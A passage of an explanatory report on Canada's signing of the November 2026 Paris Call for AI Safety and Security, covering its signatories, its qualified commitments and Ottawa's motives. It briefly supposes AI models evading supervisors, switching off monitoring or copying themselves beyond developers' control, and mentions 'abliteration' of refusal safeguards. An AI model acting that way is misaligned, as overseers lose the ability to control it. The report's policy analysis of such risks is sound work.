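# Canada's signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026

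## What did Canada sign, and who signed with it?

Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration on the most capable AI models, on 9 November 2026, the day French President Emmanuel Macron launched it at the Élysée Palace in Paris. At least five other states signed that day, as did AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two Canadian organisations also signed: Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models, and LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation in Montreal. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

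The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing these models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to warn one another of dangerous incidents. None of these promises is legally binding. The main question about Canada's signature is whether they can still change what governments and companies do, which depends partly on what kind of document this is and who supports it.

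### The meeting of 9 November

Macron held his meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry as part of a programme called Global Tech Thinkers. The group that met was more senior than that description suggests. In a post on X, reproduced in Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Macron counted about fifty participants, some in Paris and some on video: heads of state and government, the heads of the largest AI laboratories, researchers and experts. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi and British prime minister Andy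 Burnham all joined by video.

The United States did not sign, although Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. The leaders of Britain and Japan certainly attended, but it is uncertain whether their countries signed.

Ottawa made its announcement the same day in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a statement on the prime minister's website that lists the signatories before the text. Canada is listed under "Heads of States and Governments". Mark Carney is Canada's head of government, so the signature is his by virtue of his office. But the list names countries rather than leaders, so it doesn't show whether Carney took part in the discussion himself or sent someone else.

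The word "verification", meaning checks on whether the parties do what they have promised, is missing from the Canadian version's passage on what the participants agreed was urgent. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), that passage calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", and the Dutch government published the same wording. The most likely explanation is that Ottawa published a slightly older draft. Its page is time-stamped 13:40, which, if it is local time, was 19:40 in Paris, almost an hour before the Élysée posted its text at 20:35. The omission does not reduce what Canada promised, because the word belongs to the preamble and not to the list of commitments. It is still awkward, because critics attack the text for having no means of enforcement.

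### Three terms

A *declaration* is a political statement that creates no legal duty and carries no penalty, unlike a treaty, which binds states under international law, or a statute, which courts and regulators can enforce. Parts of the Paris Call sound like law. For example, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards. But national authorities set or recognise those standards, so any legal force has to come from the standards. If Ottawa or Cohere ignored the whole text, no court could enforce it against them, though they would be embarrassed and might lose the trust of the other signatories.

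A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. The Paris Call places its most specific duties on "developers of frontier models", meaning companies that train such models rather than only use them. It doesn't list the models it covers or set a threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, as legislation often does. Each company must therefore judge whether the duties apply to it. The answer is fairly clear for OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so for several of the smaller signatories, including Cohere.

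*Independent evaluation* means testing of a model's abilities and risks by qualified people outside the company that made it. The testers might try to get the model to help with a cyberattack, or give it a task in which it could evade its supervisors and see whether it does. Companies also run such tests themselves, but they have an interest in a good result. Some outside evaluators are private organisations, and others are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose expertise Burnham offered to the other participants on 9 November. An evaluator is less independent if it relies on the developer for access to the model or needs the developer's permission to publish, and the Paris Call does not specify how independent an evaluator must be.

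### The earlier initiatives behind the text

The Paris Call describes itself as a continuation of earlier work and names five initiatives in one sentence, without explaining any of them.

- **The Hiroshima process** (2023): under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- **The Frontier AI Safety Commitments** (Seoul, May 2024): sixteen companies initially promised to publish how they would measure severe risks from their models, and at what level of risk they would stop.
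- **The G7 meeting at Evian** (June 2026): leaders and business executives discussed the deployment of AI over a working lunch on 17 June.
- **The UN Security Council meeting** (23 September 2026): a session on AI in the UN body responsible for international peace and security, where the United States and China hold permanent seats.
- **The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models** (21 September 2026): leaders from more than twenty countries asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems.

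Two of these bear directly on how the Paris Call came about. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that at Evian in June, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, and Altman asked for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up guardrails. The November meeting, which brought together heads of government and heads of laboratories, looks much like what the two men had asked for. *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026), a page on the University of Toronto's G7 website, includes Carney and US President Donald Trump among the expected participants. The page is current as of 13 June, four days before the lunch, so it does not show who attended, and it still lists Shigeru Ishiba as Japan's leader, months after Takaichi had replaced him.

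France had not signed the September call when it came out, which Le Monde Informatique reported in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, Macron hosted a declaration that cites the same call as part of its groundwork. A government can approve of a text it did not sign, and these lists record little more than who had signed on a particular day, so they are a limited guide to who supports what.

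The Paris Call is easily confused with an older Paris document. In February 2025 France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, which drew participants from more than 100 countries and ended with the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). That statement concerned AI that is sustainable and inclusive "for people and the planet". The November 2026 declaration is a separate text with a much narrower subject, the safety and security of frontier models, and companies signed it alongside states. It also goes by different names, which adds to the confusion. Macron calls it a Call, the Canadian government calls it a "joint declaration", and the Dutch government calls it the "Paris Declaration".

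### Who signed

Canada and the Netherlands, which both signed, have published lists of the signatories that differ. Canada's list is dated 9 November 2026, and the Dutch list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is dated 10 November.

| | Ottawa's list, 9 November | The Hague's list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
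| Companies | Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

Among the companies, Mistral AI is the leading French developer of language models, and Domyn is an Italian developer of them. Black Forest Labs, in Germany, makes models that generate images. Synthesia, in London, makes AI-generated video presenters, and Sakana AI is a research company in Tokyo. Hugging Face runs the main public site for downloading open models. Among the civil society groups, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect work on AI risk, and Ifri is a French institute that studies international relations.

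The Dutch list probably omits civil society groups because it has headings only for heads of state and government and for companies. Stanciuc also counts LawZero among the research groups that support the declaration.

The three additional states, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, are harder to explain. They may have joined late, since the Dutch list is the newer of the two and Ottawa noted on its page that the declaration remained open to new endorsements and that the list "is being updated". But the Dutch government introduces its list with the same sentence as Canada does, according to which everyone signed on Monday 9 November. Ottawa last edited its page at 19:28 that evening, when it was already past one in the morning in Paris, and the page still showed six states. Stanciuc was also still counting six on the evening of 10 November, more than nine hours after the Dutch list appeared,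 though she may well have worked from the same original list as Ottawa, in which case her count does not independently confirm Ottawa's.

Britain's own account does not settle whether it signed. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, spoke of the risks of AI and its uses in cancer and dementia treatment, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It does not mention a declaration. Governments usually announce what they sign, so the omission is some evidence that Britain did not sign, but the timing weakens that evidence. Downing Street published its release at 17:18 London time, well over an hour before even Ottawa had posted the declaration's text, and a British signature later that evening would be consistent with everything on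 record.

Some evidence suggests that Japan did not sign, although the Dutch list includes it. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports Takaichi's appeal for countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, and her hope of hosting an AI summit soon, but does not mention a signature. On 11 November, a day after the Dutch list came out, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that she had not signed the final document. Ziegler writes for a German-language news site about Japan, and a government's list would normally be the better source, but only Ziegler addresses the question directly. The one company missing from the Dutch list, Sakana AI, is also Japanese, so a clerk may have confused the company with the country. This is a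 guess, and it would not explain Britain or Sierra Leone.

For Sierra Leone, the Dutch list is the only evidence there is.

The conflict remains unresolved. The latest official list, dated 10 November, names nine states. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway are undisputed signatories. Britain and Sierra Leone may well have signed, but Japan's signature is too doubtful to rely on without confirmation from the Japanese government. Nine companies appear on both lists, and Sakana AI is probably a tenth signatory.

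Canada and Cohere appear on both lists, so the uncertainty affects who else signed but not what either of them committed to. If the shorter list is right, Canada and France are the only G7 members to have signed, and no state other than France has brought in a government testing body as large and experienced as Britain's. If the longer list is right, four G7 members have signed, and the United States, Germany and Italy have not.

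## What does the text ask of governments and of companies?

All signatories of the Paris Call signed the same text, but governments and companies made different promises in it. Some clauses apply to all signatories, others only to "policy makers" or only to developers of frontier models. In some clauses the signatories "commit" to definite actions, while in others they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that a matter is important.

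No court can enforce the text, but its choice of verbs decides what anyone can later hold against a signatory. If a government commits to offering whistleblowers a confidential channel and still has none two years later, it has broken its word. If it recognises a need for clearer laws, it has kept its word simply by signing, and it is hard to see how it could break it later. "Can" and "could" are weaker still, since they only name possibilities.

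The table gives the main clauses in the order of the full English text on Government.nl.

| Clause | Who | Verb | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | All | "are committed to establishing" | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Publishing findings, with a shared repository | All | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Complying with safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
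| Clearer law on liability | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Only "large-scale damages" |
| Disclosing abilities, limitations and known risks | Frontier developers | "commit to disclose" | None |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Frontier developers | "commit to" | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices" |
| Means of shutting a model down | Frontier developers | "commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
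| Removal of safeguards | Frontier developers | "acknowledge" | While preserving the benefits of open-weight models |
| Internal governance | Frontier developers | "recognize the importance"; "are committed to working on" | None |
| Incident reporting | All | "recognize the value" | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | "systemic risks"; "reasonable grounds" |

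The text uses the plain verb "commit to" for only five specific promises: to comply with safety standards, disclose what a model can do, support outside evaluation, build a means of shutdown and offer channels to whistleblowers. Frontier developers alone made three of these, governments alone made one, and everyone made the promise about standards. The headings of the three commitments are a poor guide to where the firm promises are. Four of the five come under the second heading, in which the signatories only affirm a "principle of responsibility and accountability". In the third, they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but most of the detail below it is about recognising the value of these measures.

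Macron's summary on X, which Stanciuc reproduces, is stronger than the text. He wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for model developers. "Everyone" cannot mean everyone at the meeting, since Bessent took part and the United States did not sign. The developers accepted independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories agreed to publish only what is not sensitive. The text contains little about alerts beyond the heading.

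### A common way of testing models

Under the first commitment, policy makers, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. If one laboratory tests its model's hacking ability with short puzzles and another tests its model on a simulated company network, both may report reassuring results, but an official in Ottawa could not tell from the reports which model was more dangerous. Shared technical standards, tools and methods would make such results comparable, provided they were updated as the models advanced.

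The signatories focus mainly on two groups of risks. The first is misuse of AI, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second comes from models that act with growing autonomy or are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The text explicitly includes loss of control in this second group.

The signatories "are committed to establishing" a framework, which is fairly strong wording, but very little about the framework is fixed. Common standards "would" support it, and it is to build on existing frameworks. That is sensible because governments and companies have already put years into the earlier initiatives, though the wording would also let a signatory present work it was already doing as its contribution. The text names one existing body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation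 and Science, through which government AI institutes cooperate on testing. The signatories recognise the role that such networks "can play" in making methods and results comparable across regions, but do not assign the network any task.

Canada already has a smaller arrangement of this kind with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) was published on 13 October, four weeks before the Paris meeting. It announced that the two governments would share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, exchange good practice in evaluation and work together on technical standards. It also renewed cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that researches the risks of advanced AI. The partnership stands whether or not Britain signed the Paris Call. Although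 the two countries are close allies and their institutes already cooperate, they were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations in October 2026. A framework for six or more states and about ten companies will be harder to agree on and may take longer.

In the second part of this commitment, the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can consult. The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols (instructions for testers who act as attackers), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. That list is optional, so a repository with only some of these would still fulfil the promise.

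It is unclear which evaluations "our" covers. If it covers every test that a signatory runs, then OpenAI and Cohere have agreed to publish the harmless part of their internal results, which would be a considerable promise. If it covers only tests under the common framework, they don't have to publish anything until the framework exists. The broad reading fits the grammar better, because all the signatories speak as "we" throughout, but a company could defend the narrow one.

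The limit to "non-sensitive" results is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helped a tester to design a weapon would itself be dangerous. But the results that matter most to the public are often sensitive. An evaluator could usually publish the conclusion without the method, for instance that a model gives real help to a novice attacker. The text does not require even that, and each signatory decides for itself what is sensitive. Openness also has a technical drawback, because developers may train on published test questions, deliberately or not, and the test then measures memory as much as ability.

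### Standards and liability

The commitment on safety standards is the most forcefully worded and probably the hardest to apply. Every signatory promises "strict compliance" with standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. For companies this means obeying the standards, and for governments it presumably means supervising companies, though the sentence does not separate the two. The commitment applies "across the model lifecycle", from design and training to withdrawal.

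The word "recognized" is useful to a country such as Canada because it lets a government adopt the standards of an international standards body or another state instead of writing its own. No clause obliges a government to do either, although the preamble describes rigorous evaluation standards as an "absolute necessity". If a government does neither, its companies have no standards to comply with, and their firmest promise requires nothing of them. A company that sells in several countries may be subject to several national authorities, and the text does not say which takes precedence.

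The text also states that clear incentives "can be used" to encourage attention to safety from the design phase onwards, but it doesn't commit anyone to using them. A government might, for example, favour models that have passed an outside evaluation in its own purchases.

The clause on liability applies only to policy makers, who "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Suppose a company in California trains a model, a Canadian firm builds it into software for managing power grids, and the software fails in Norway. The Norwegian victims need to know whether to sue the grid operator, the Canadian firm or the Californian developer, in which country's courts, and under whose law. Existing rules on product liability and jurisdiction would give an answer, but it might differ among the three countries,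 and the Canadian firm could not easily insure itself against such a poorly defined risk.

None of the governments promised to pass a law clarifying liability or to negotiate one with the others. They gave two purposes for clarifying it, protecting the people affected and giving AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development", and these can conflict. A statute that made developers pay for all the damage their models cause would be clear, but so would one that capped their liability at a small sum. Either would meet the need for clarity that the governments recognised, so the clause cannot be cited as support for stricter liability.

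### What developers of frontier models promised

Developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The qualifier "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" comes later in the same sentence and, judging by the punctuation, applies only to outside evaluation, not to disclosure. The sentence does not specify to whom a developer must disclose, when, or in how much detail, so a developer that publishes a report with each release can reasonably say it has complied. Because the commitment covers only known risks, a developer that has never tested its model for a particular danger has no such risk to disclose.

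In a less familiar provision, developers commit to implement "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". Product rules usually take effect when a company puts something on the market. Before then, a frontier model may spend months training on thousands of chips, gaining abilities and possibly running code or using other software as part of its exercises. After training, the company's staff may use the model for a long while before any customer sees it, often to write the company's software. A model that misbehaved in either period could do damage inside the developer's own systems, and a safeguard that took effect only at release would not prevent it.

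However, the developers promised only to have such a mechanism, not to use it, and the text lists no events that should trigger it. Companies that also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 have promised to say at what level of risk they would stop, but those that signed only the Paris Call have not. The examples in brackets, "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", weaken the promise further, because a developer could argue that a means of restricting a model is enough.

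The mechanism only has to cover operations "within their control". A developer can stop a model on servers it runs, but not copies that customers keep on their own machines. Read literally, the phrase would also exempt a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since it is close to the loss of control that the first commitment is supposed to prevent. Because developers cannot shut down copies they cannot reach, the clause has good reason to start with training, when the model is still on the developer's own machines.

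Open-weight models raise the same difficulty permanently, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Developers normally train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The text mentions "abliteration", which alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities. The developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety, but they promise no particular step.

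Most people who remove safeguards from models are outsiders who did not sign the text. The text also has no clause for websites that distribute altered models. Hugging Face, which runs the main one, is a signatory, but it is covered only by the general principle that every actor is responsible according to its role. The disclosure clause may be more useful here than the safeguards clause. If a developer knows that others can easily remove its model's safeguards, that is a known risk, which it has committed to disclose.

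The developers' last clause concerns how they run themselves. They "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of emergent capabilities (abilities that a model develops without anyone training it for them), rigorous internal red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect internal researchers. Because "must" depends on "recognize", the developers accepted only that these practices are important. In the next sentence, they go a little further and are "committed to working on" a governance structure with clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, though this wording does not require them to complete it by any particular date.

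### If a developer refuses an outside evaluator

The clause on independent evaluation has more qualifiers than any other, and their effect is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a developer plans to release a frontier model in three weeks. A government institute asks for access to test how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The developer refuses, saying its own staff have already run such tests. Has it broken the Paris Call?

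The developer promised to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". Even without the qualifiers, one refusal would not clearly break this promise. The developer did not promise to open every model to outsiders, admit every evaluator that asks, or do so before release. If it has already let in a private testing company, or offers the institute access a month after the launch, it is supporting evaluation in some sense.

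"Where appropriate" makes a breach harder to show, and it appears twice in the sentence, the second time as "as appropriate". No one has the job of deciding what is appropriate, so the developer decides first. It could cite trade secrets, the risk of model theft during the test, or a lack of engineers to help the testers, and some of these reasons may be good.

Under the phrase "proportionate to the risk", a more dangerous model warrants more outside testing, so a developer's refusal is difficult to defend if its own tests found that the model gave attackers real help. But the developer holds the evidence about the risk, and the institute made its request to check that evidence. A developer that rated its own model as low-risk could use that rating to refuse access to the people who might have disputed it.

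The phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" does not specify whose practices count. If it means the developer's own, a company that had given the institute access before each of its last three releases would be departing from its practice by refusing now, while a company that had never given outsiders access could refuse and still be consistent. This reading is lenient towards the companies with the worst records. If the phrase means the industry's practices, a company that refuses what its competitors allow is in a weaker position, and the clause would become more demanding as outside testing spread. The second reading would be a better rule, but the wording does not favour it.

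The developer must also consider the earlier promise on safety standards, which mentions "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without the qualifier "where appropriate". If a national authority has recognised a standard that requires outside testing before release, the refusal breaks that promise and may well break national law too. If there is no such standard, the institute could still argue that third-party evaluation is required anyway. That argument is rather weak, because the grammar ties the evaluation to the standards, and readers of legal texts usually let a specific clause, here the one for frontier developers, prevail over a general one.

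On the wording alone, and without such a standard, the refusal is not a breach. The closest case to a breach would be a developer that refused every outside evaluator, gave no reason, and released a model that its own tests had rated as dangerous. Critics could fairly say that this developer had broken its commitment, though no body exists to rule on it. A small change in wording would have made the promise testable, such as committing developers to give at least one independent evaluator access to each frontier model before release.

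### Incidents, early warnings and whistleblowers

The third commitment is again for policy makers, researchers and developers together. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" to prevent one failure from setting off others, and want them to build on existing incident response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They also "recognize the value" of strengthening current reporting arrangements, so that everyone classifies incidents in the same way and shares information promptly. Alerts depend on common classification. If one company reports an event as a minor fault and another reports the same kind of event as a serious incident, a government that receives both reports may respond to the wrong one.

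The information to be shared covers serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" (presumably cases where a system acts outside its developer's control), and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last category is the most ambitious because it includes near misses, such as a model trying and failing to switch off its monitoring software in a laboratory test. Such an attempt does no harm, and the company has strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, but another developer training a similar model would badly want to know.

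Reports could go from companies to governments, between governments, or between companies. The signatories recognised a value in such reporting but did not commit to it. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but do not commit to exploring or creating one. A company that had a near miss the week after signing and told nobody would have acted against the spirit of the heading but would not have broken any specific promise.

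The clause on whistleblowers is much firmer. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the only specific promise that governments made by themselves using the verb "commit". It also makes up for some of the weakness elsewhere. Outside evaluators and regulators rely on what a company chooses to show them or reports, but an employee may know about a failed test, an unreleased model or a warning that managers ignored.

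The clause has two limits, both fairly ordinary. The concern must be about "systemic risks", which the text does not define, so an employee complaining about a single faulty product might not qualify. The person must also have "reasonable grounds", which should protect someone who is honestly mistaken.

An engineer at an AI company has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and her employer could dismiss or sue her for sending a test result to an official. A government could set up a confidential mailbox in a week, but for her to report "without fear", as promised, the law must also protect her from dismissal and lawsuits. The text doesn't say which public body should receive the reports or whether that body must investigate them, so Canada and the other governments will each have to decide.

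### Differences between the published versions

The English versions agree closely, except that the preamble in Canada's version lacks the word "verification". The passages on the common framework, publishing findings and strict compliance with standards read the same on the Prime Minister of Canada website and Government.nl.

If the Canadian page was based on an older draft, that would explain why the word was missing at first, but not fully why it stayed out. Someone edited the page almost five hours after the Élysée posted its English version, though they may have been thinking only of the list of signatories. The one-word difference between the two pages is not evidence that Canada objected to verification, and there is no other evidence that it did.

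The French title also differs. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), published at the same minute as the English version, uses only "sécurité" for "safety and security". The difference is linguistic, since "sécurité" can cover both ideas, and the French text's opening sentence distinguishes them with the adjectives "sûre" and "sécurisée".

The preamble lists four urgent results: transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The disclosure clause covers transparency, the third commitment covers incident reporting and the first covers risk management. No commitment mentions verification by name. The closest provisions are oversight by national authorities and outside evaluation of models. Both are checks on developers, and no clause provides for anyone to check whether governments have kept their promises.

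### What the text leaves out

The preamble refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", but none of the commitments has a deadline, including those on the common framework, the repository and the whistleblower channels. The signatories also did not agree to meet again to review progress.

The signatories did not agree on risk thresholds either, as Stanciuc also points out. A threshold is a measured level of danger at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards, delaying a release or stopping training. One threshold might be a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended network without human help. Without shared thresholds, two developers can get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release while both respecting the Paris Call. The common framework could supply thresholds later, since it covers risk management as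 well as evaluation, but the text does not ask for them.

The declaration also sets up no secretariat, meaning a permanent staff to do the joint work. It does not say who will host the repository, set the standard format for findings, follow up with signatories who send nothing, or pass on alerts that arrive outside working hours. Governments could divide these jobs informally or leave them to the existing network of institutes, which may be enough for a small group. Until the jobs are assigned, each signatory can wait for another to start the work.

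The text also contains no penalties, as one would expect in a declaration. It lacks the milder measures that some voluntary agreements have, such as a yearly report from each signatory, a public list of what each has done, or a procedure for removing a company that ignores its promises. Any record of whether Canada and Cohere keep their promises will have to come from journalists, researchers and the signatories themselves.

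## Why did the Canadian government sign?

The signatories of the Paris Call wrote that they wanted to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" (the use of AI by people, firms and public bodies). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026), a report for the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, presented this as the declaration's purpose. But the phrase comes from the joint text, which France, Bahrain and OpenAI also signed, so it cannot explain why Canada in particular did. What Prime Minister Mark Carney and Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, said and did in the preceding months is better evidence.

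Both men argued publicly for international action on frontier models. Judging by the government's other statements, Canada's wish for closer ties with France and the rest of Europe was probably a second reason for signing, though neither man made that connection in his reported remarks.

### The argument from trust

The opening paragraph of the declaration on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists the "adoption of reliable AI systems" among the drivers of economic, scientific and social progress. A later clause on safety standards says outside evaluation is meant "to foster the necessary trust". Together, the two passages amount to an argument that safety rules lead people to use AI more.

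A hospital might consider buying an AI system to summarise patients' records. Its managers cannot inspect the model themselves, and they know that the supplier wants a sale. If they doubt the supplier's claims, they will put off the purchase or use the system only for trivial work. A credible test by outsiders would give them a reason to rely on the system, and the hospital would use AI for more of its work.

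Solomon gave an example of this kind in Vancouver on 10 November, the day after Canada signed. A reporter asked him whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. He replied that there was "lots of safe AI that is tested", and that no company could develop an AI medical device and release it without approval (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

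The signatories claim that testing increases use, but they cite no evidence. The claim is believable for medical devices, because regulators approve the same product that hospitals buy. It is less obviously true of frontier models, which people use for thousands of purposes that no evaluator has examined.

### Ottawa's position before September

In late 2025, Canadian AI policy focused mostly on the economy. When the G7's industry and technology ministers met in Montréal that December, the *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) set out commitments on "AI for growth", and a separate statement offered small and medium-sized businesses a blueprint for adopting AI. According to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), warnings of a threat to humanity had largely left the headlines once the Trump administration took office, and several countries, including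 Canada, had begun to concentrate on the economic benefits.

The G7's digital ministers still said little about AI safety in May 2026. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that they acknowledged "certain risks" from AI and the possibility of malicious misuse. Their wording is weak evidence of what Ottawa believed, since the United States had to agree to it.

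In June the government published its national AI strategy, *AI for All*, and Carney promoted it on a visit to Paris that month. In a statement on the visit, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) cited the strategy as a sign that Canada was a "reliable partner in the responsible development of emerging technologies". It also emphasized the opportunities the strategy would create and the use of AI to improve lives and create jobs. Carney was therefore already promoting both AI adoption and responsible development to foreign partners five months before he signed a declaration that did the same.

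The best-documented safety measure in the strategy is $50 million for CAISI, the federal AI safety institute. Solomon later called it "another $50 million", so it apparently came on top of earlier funding. The sum is small beside the federal investment in Cohere, which is up to $1.6 billion according to a BetaKit headline linked in Scott's report. The gap suggests that building and using AI remained the larger part of federal policy, though it overstates the difference in priority, because an institute that studies models costs far less than a company that trains them.

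### What Carney and Solomon said in September

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. The Canadian Press reports that Carney told Bloomberg in the week of 14 September that the world needed international coordination. He said that "ultimately, a technology stability board" similar to the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

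From 2011 to 2018, Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies to watch for dangers to the financial system. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and members put them into effect through their own laws. With that background, he may have more faith than most in voluntary standards that national regulators later enforce, which could help explain why the declaration's lack of penalties did not deter him. He has not given this as his reason.

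Solomon was more guarded. At a conference in Montréal on 16 September, he called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing". When asked whether AI posed an existential risk to humanity, he did not answer directly. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, adding that such warnings were not new and that Canada had already taken "a lot of action".

He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by Yoshua Bengio and LawZero. LawZero calls its main approach Scientist AI and intends the system to be trustworthy from the start, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards. Canada's share seems to be half of the total, since Solomon puts the Canadian investment at $150 million in The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Jäger gives $150 million as the figure for both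 countries together, but probably mistook Canada's share for the total.

Solomon's claim of continuity has some merit, since the strategy had funded CAISI three months before the alarm, but the proposal for an international board was new. Solomon discussed it with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, having raised AI safety with other G20 countries the Friday before. He said in The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) that the board would evaluate models before their release. Supporting this didn't require believing in an existential threat, but it went well beyond the growth agenda of the previous December.

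The next day reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading this effort. He pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed rules for chatbots, and claimed a "very leading" role only for the investment in Bengio's work. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) took this to suggest that the government wasn't taking a leading role internationally. Solomon himself said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", and a week earlier he had said that no one country was trying to take credit. Such modesty could help a government persuade others to join, but it would also make sense if the government had not yet done much.

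By 10 November Solomon was speaking more plainly about frontier models. He told reporters in Vancouver that events at the frontier were "a real concern" and explained the alignment problem as the case in which "it goes rogue and does something else". He also described the board more loosely than he had in September, as a cooperative mechanism through which countries could "get together on model testing, evaluation, incident reporting, and model release".

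The Paris Call covers testing, evaluation and incident reporting, but the signatories did not agree on a joint procedure for deciding whether a model should be released, and they did not set up a board. The text Carney signed covered part of what he and Solomon were asking for. A government in that position could reasonably sign and keep pressing for the rest.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

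Seven weeks before the Paris Call, Canada had backed stronger demands in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, initiated by Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb. In NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published five days before that call's launch, Støre compared the AI companies with arms manufacturers, arguing that the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of military firms had said they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with colleagues in other countries.

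Press accounts disagree about the launch. The Finnish presidency put the statement online on Monday 21 September, and Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, reported it for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that afternoon. The Canadian Press dated it to Tuesday 22 September, the day the Dutch government published its copy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission.

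The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list of names matches this count, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight, since the statement was open to new signatures.

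The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains demands on three groups:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
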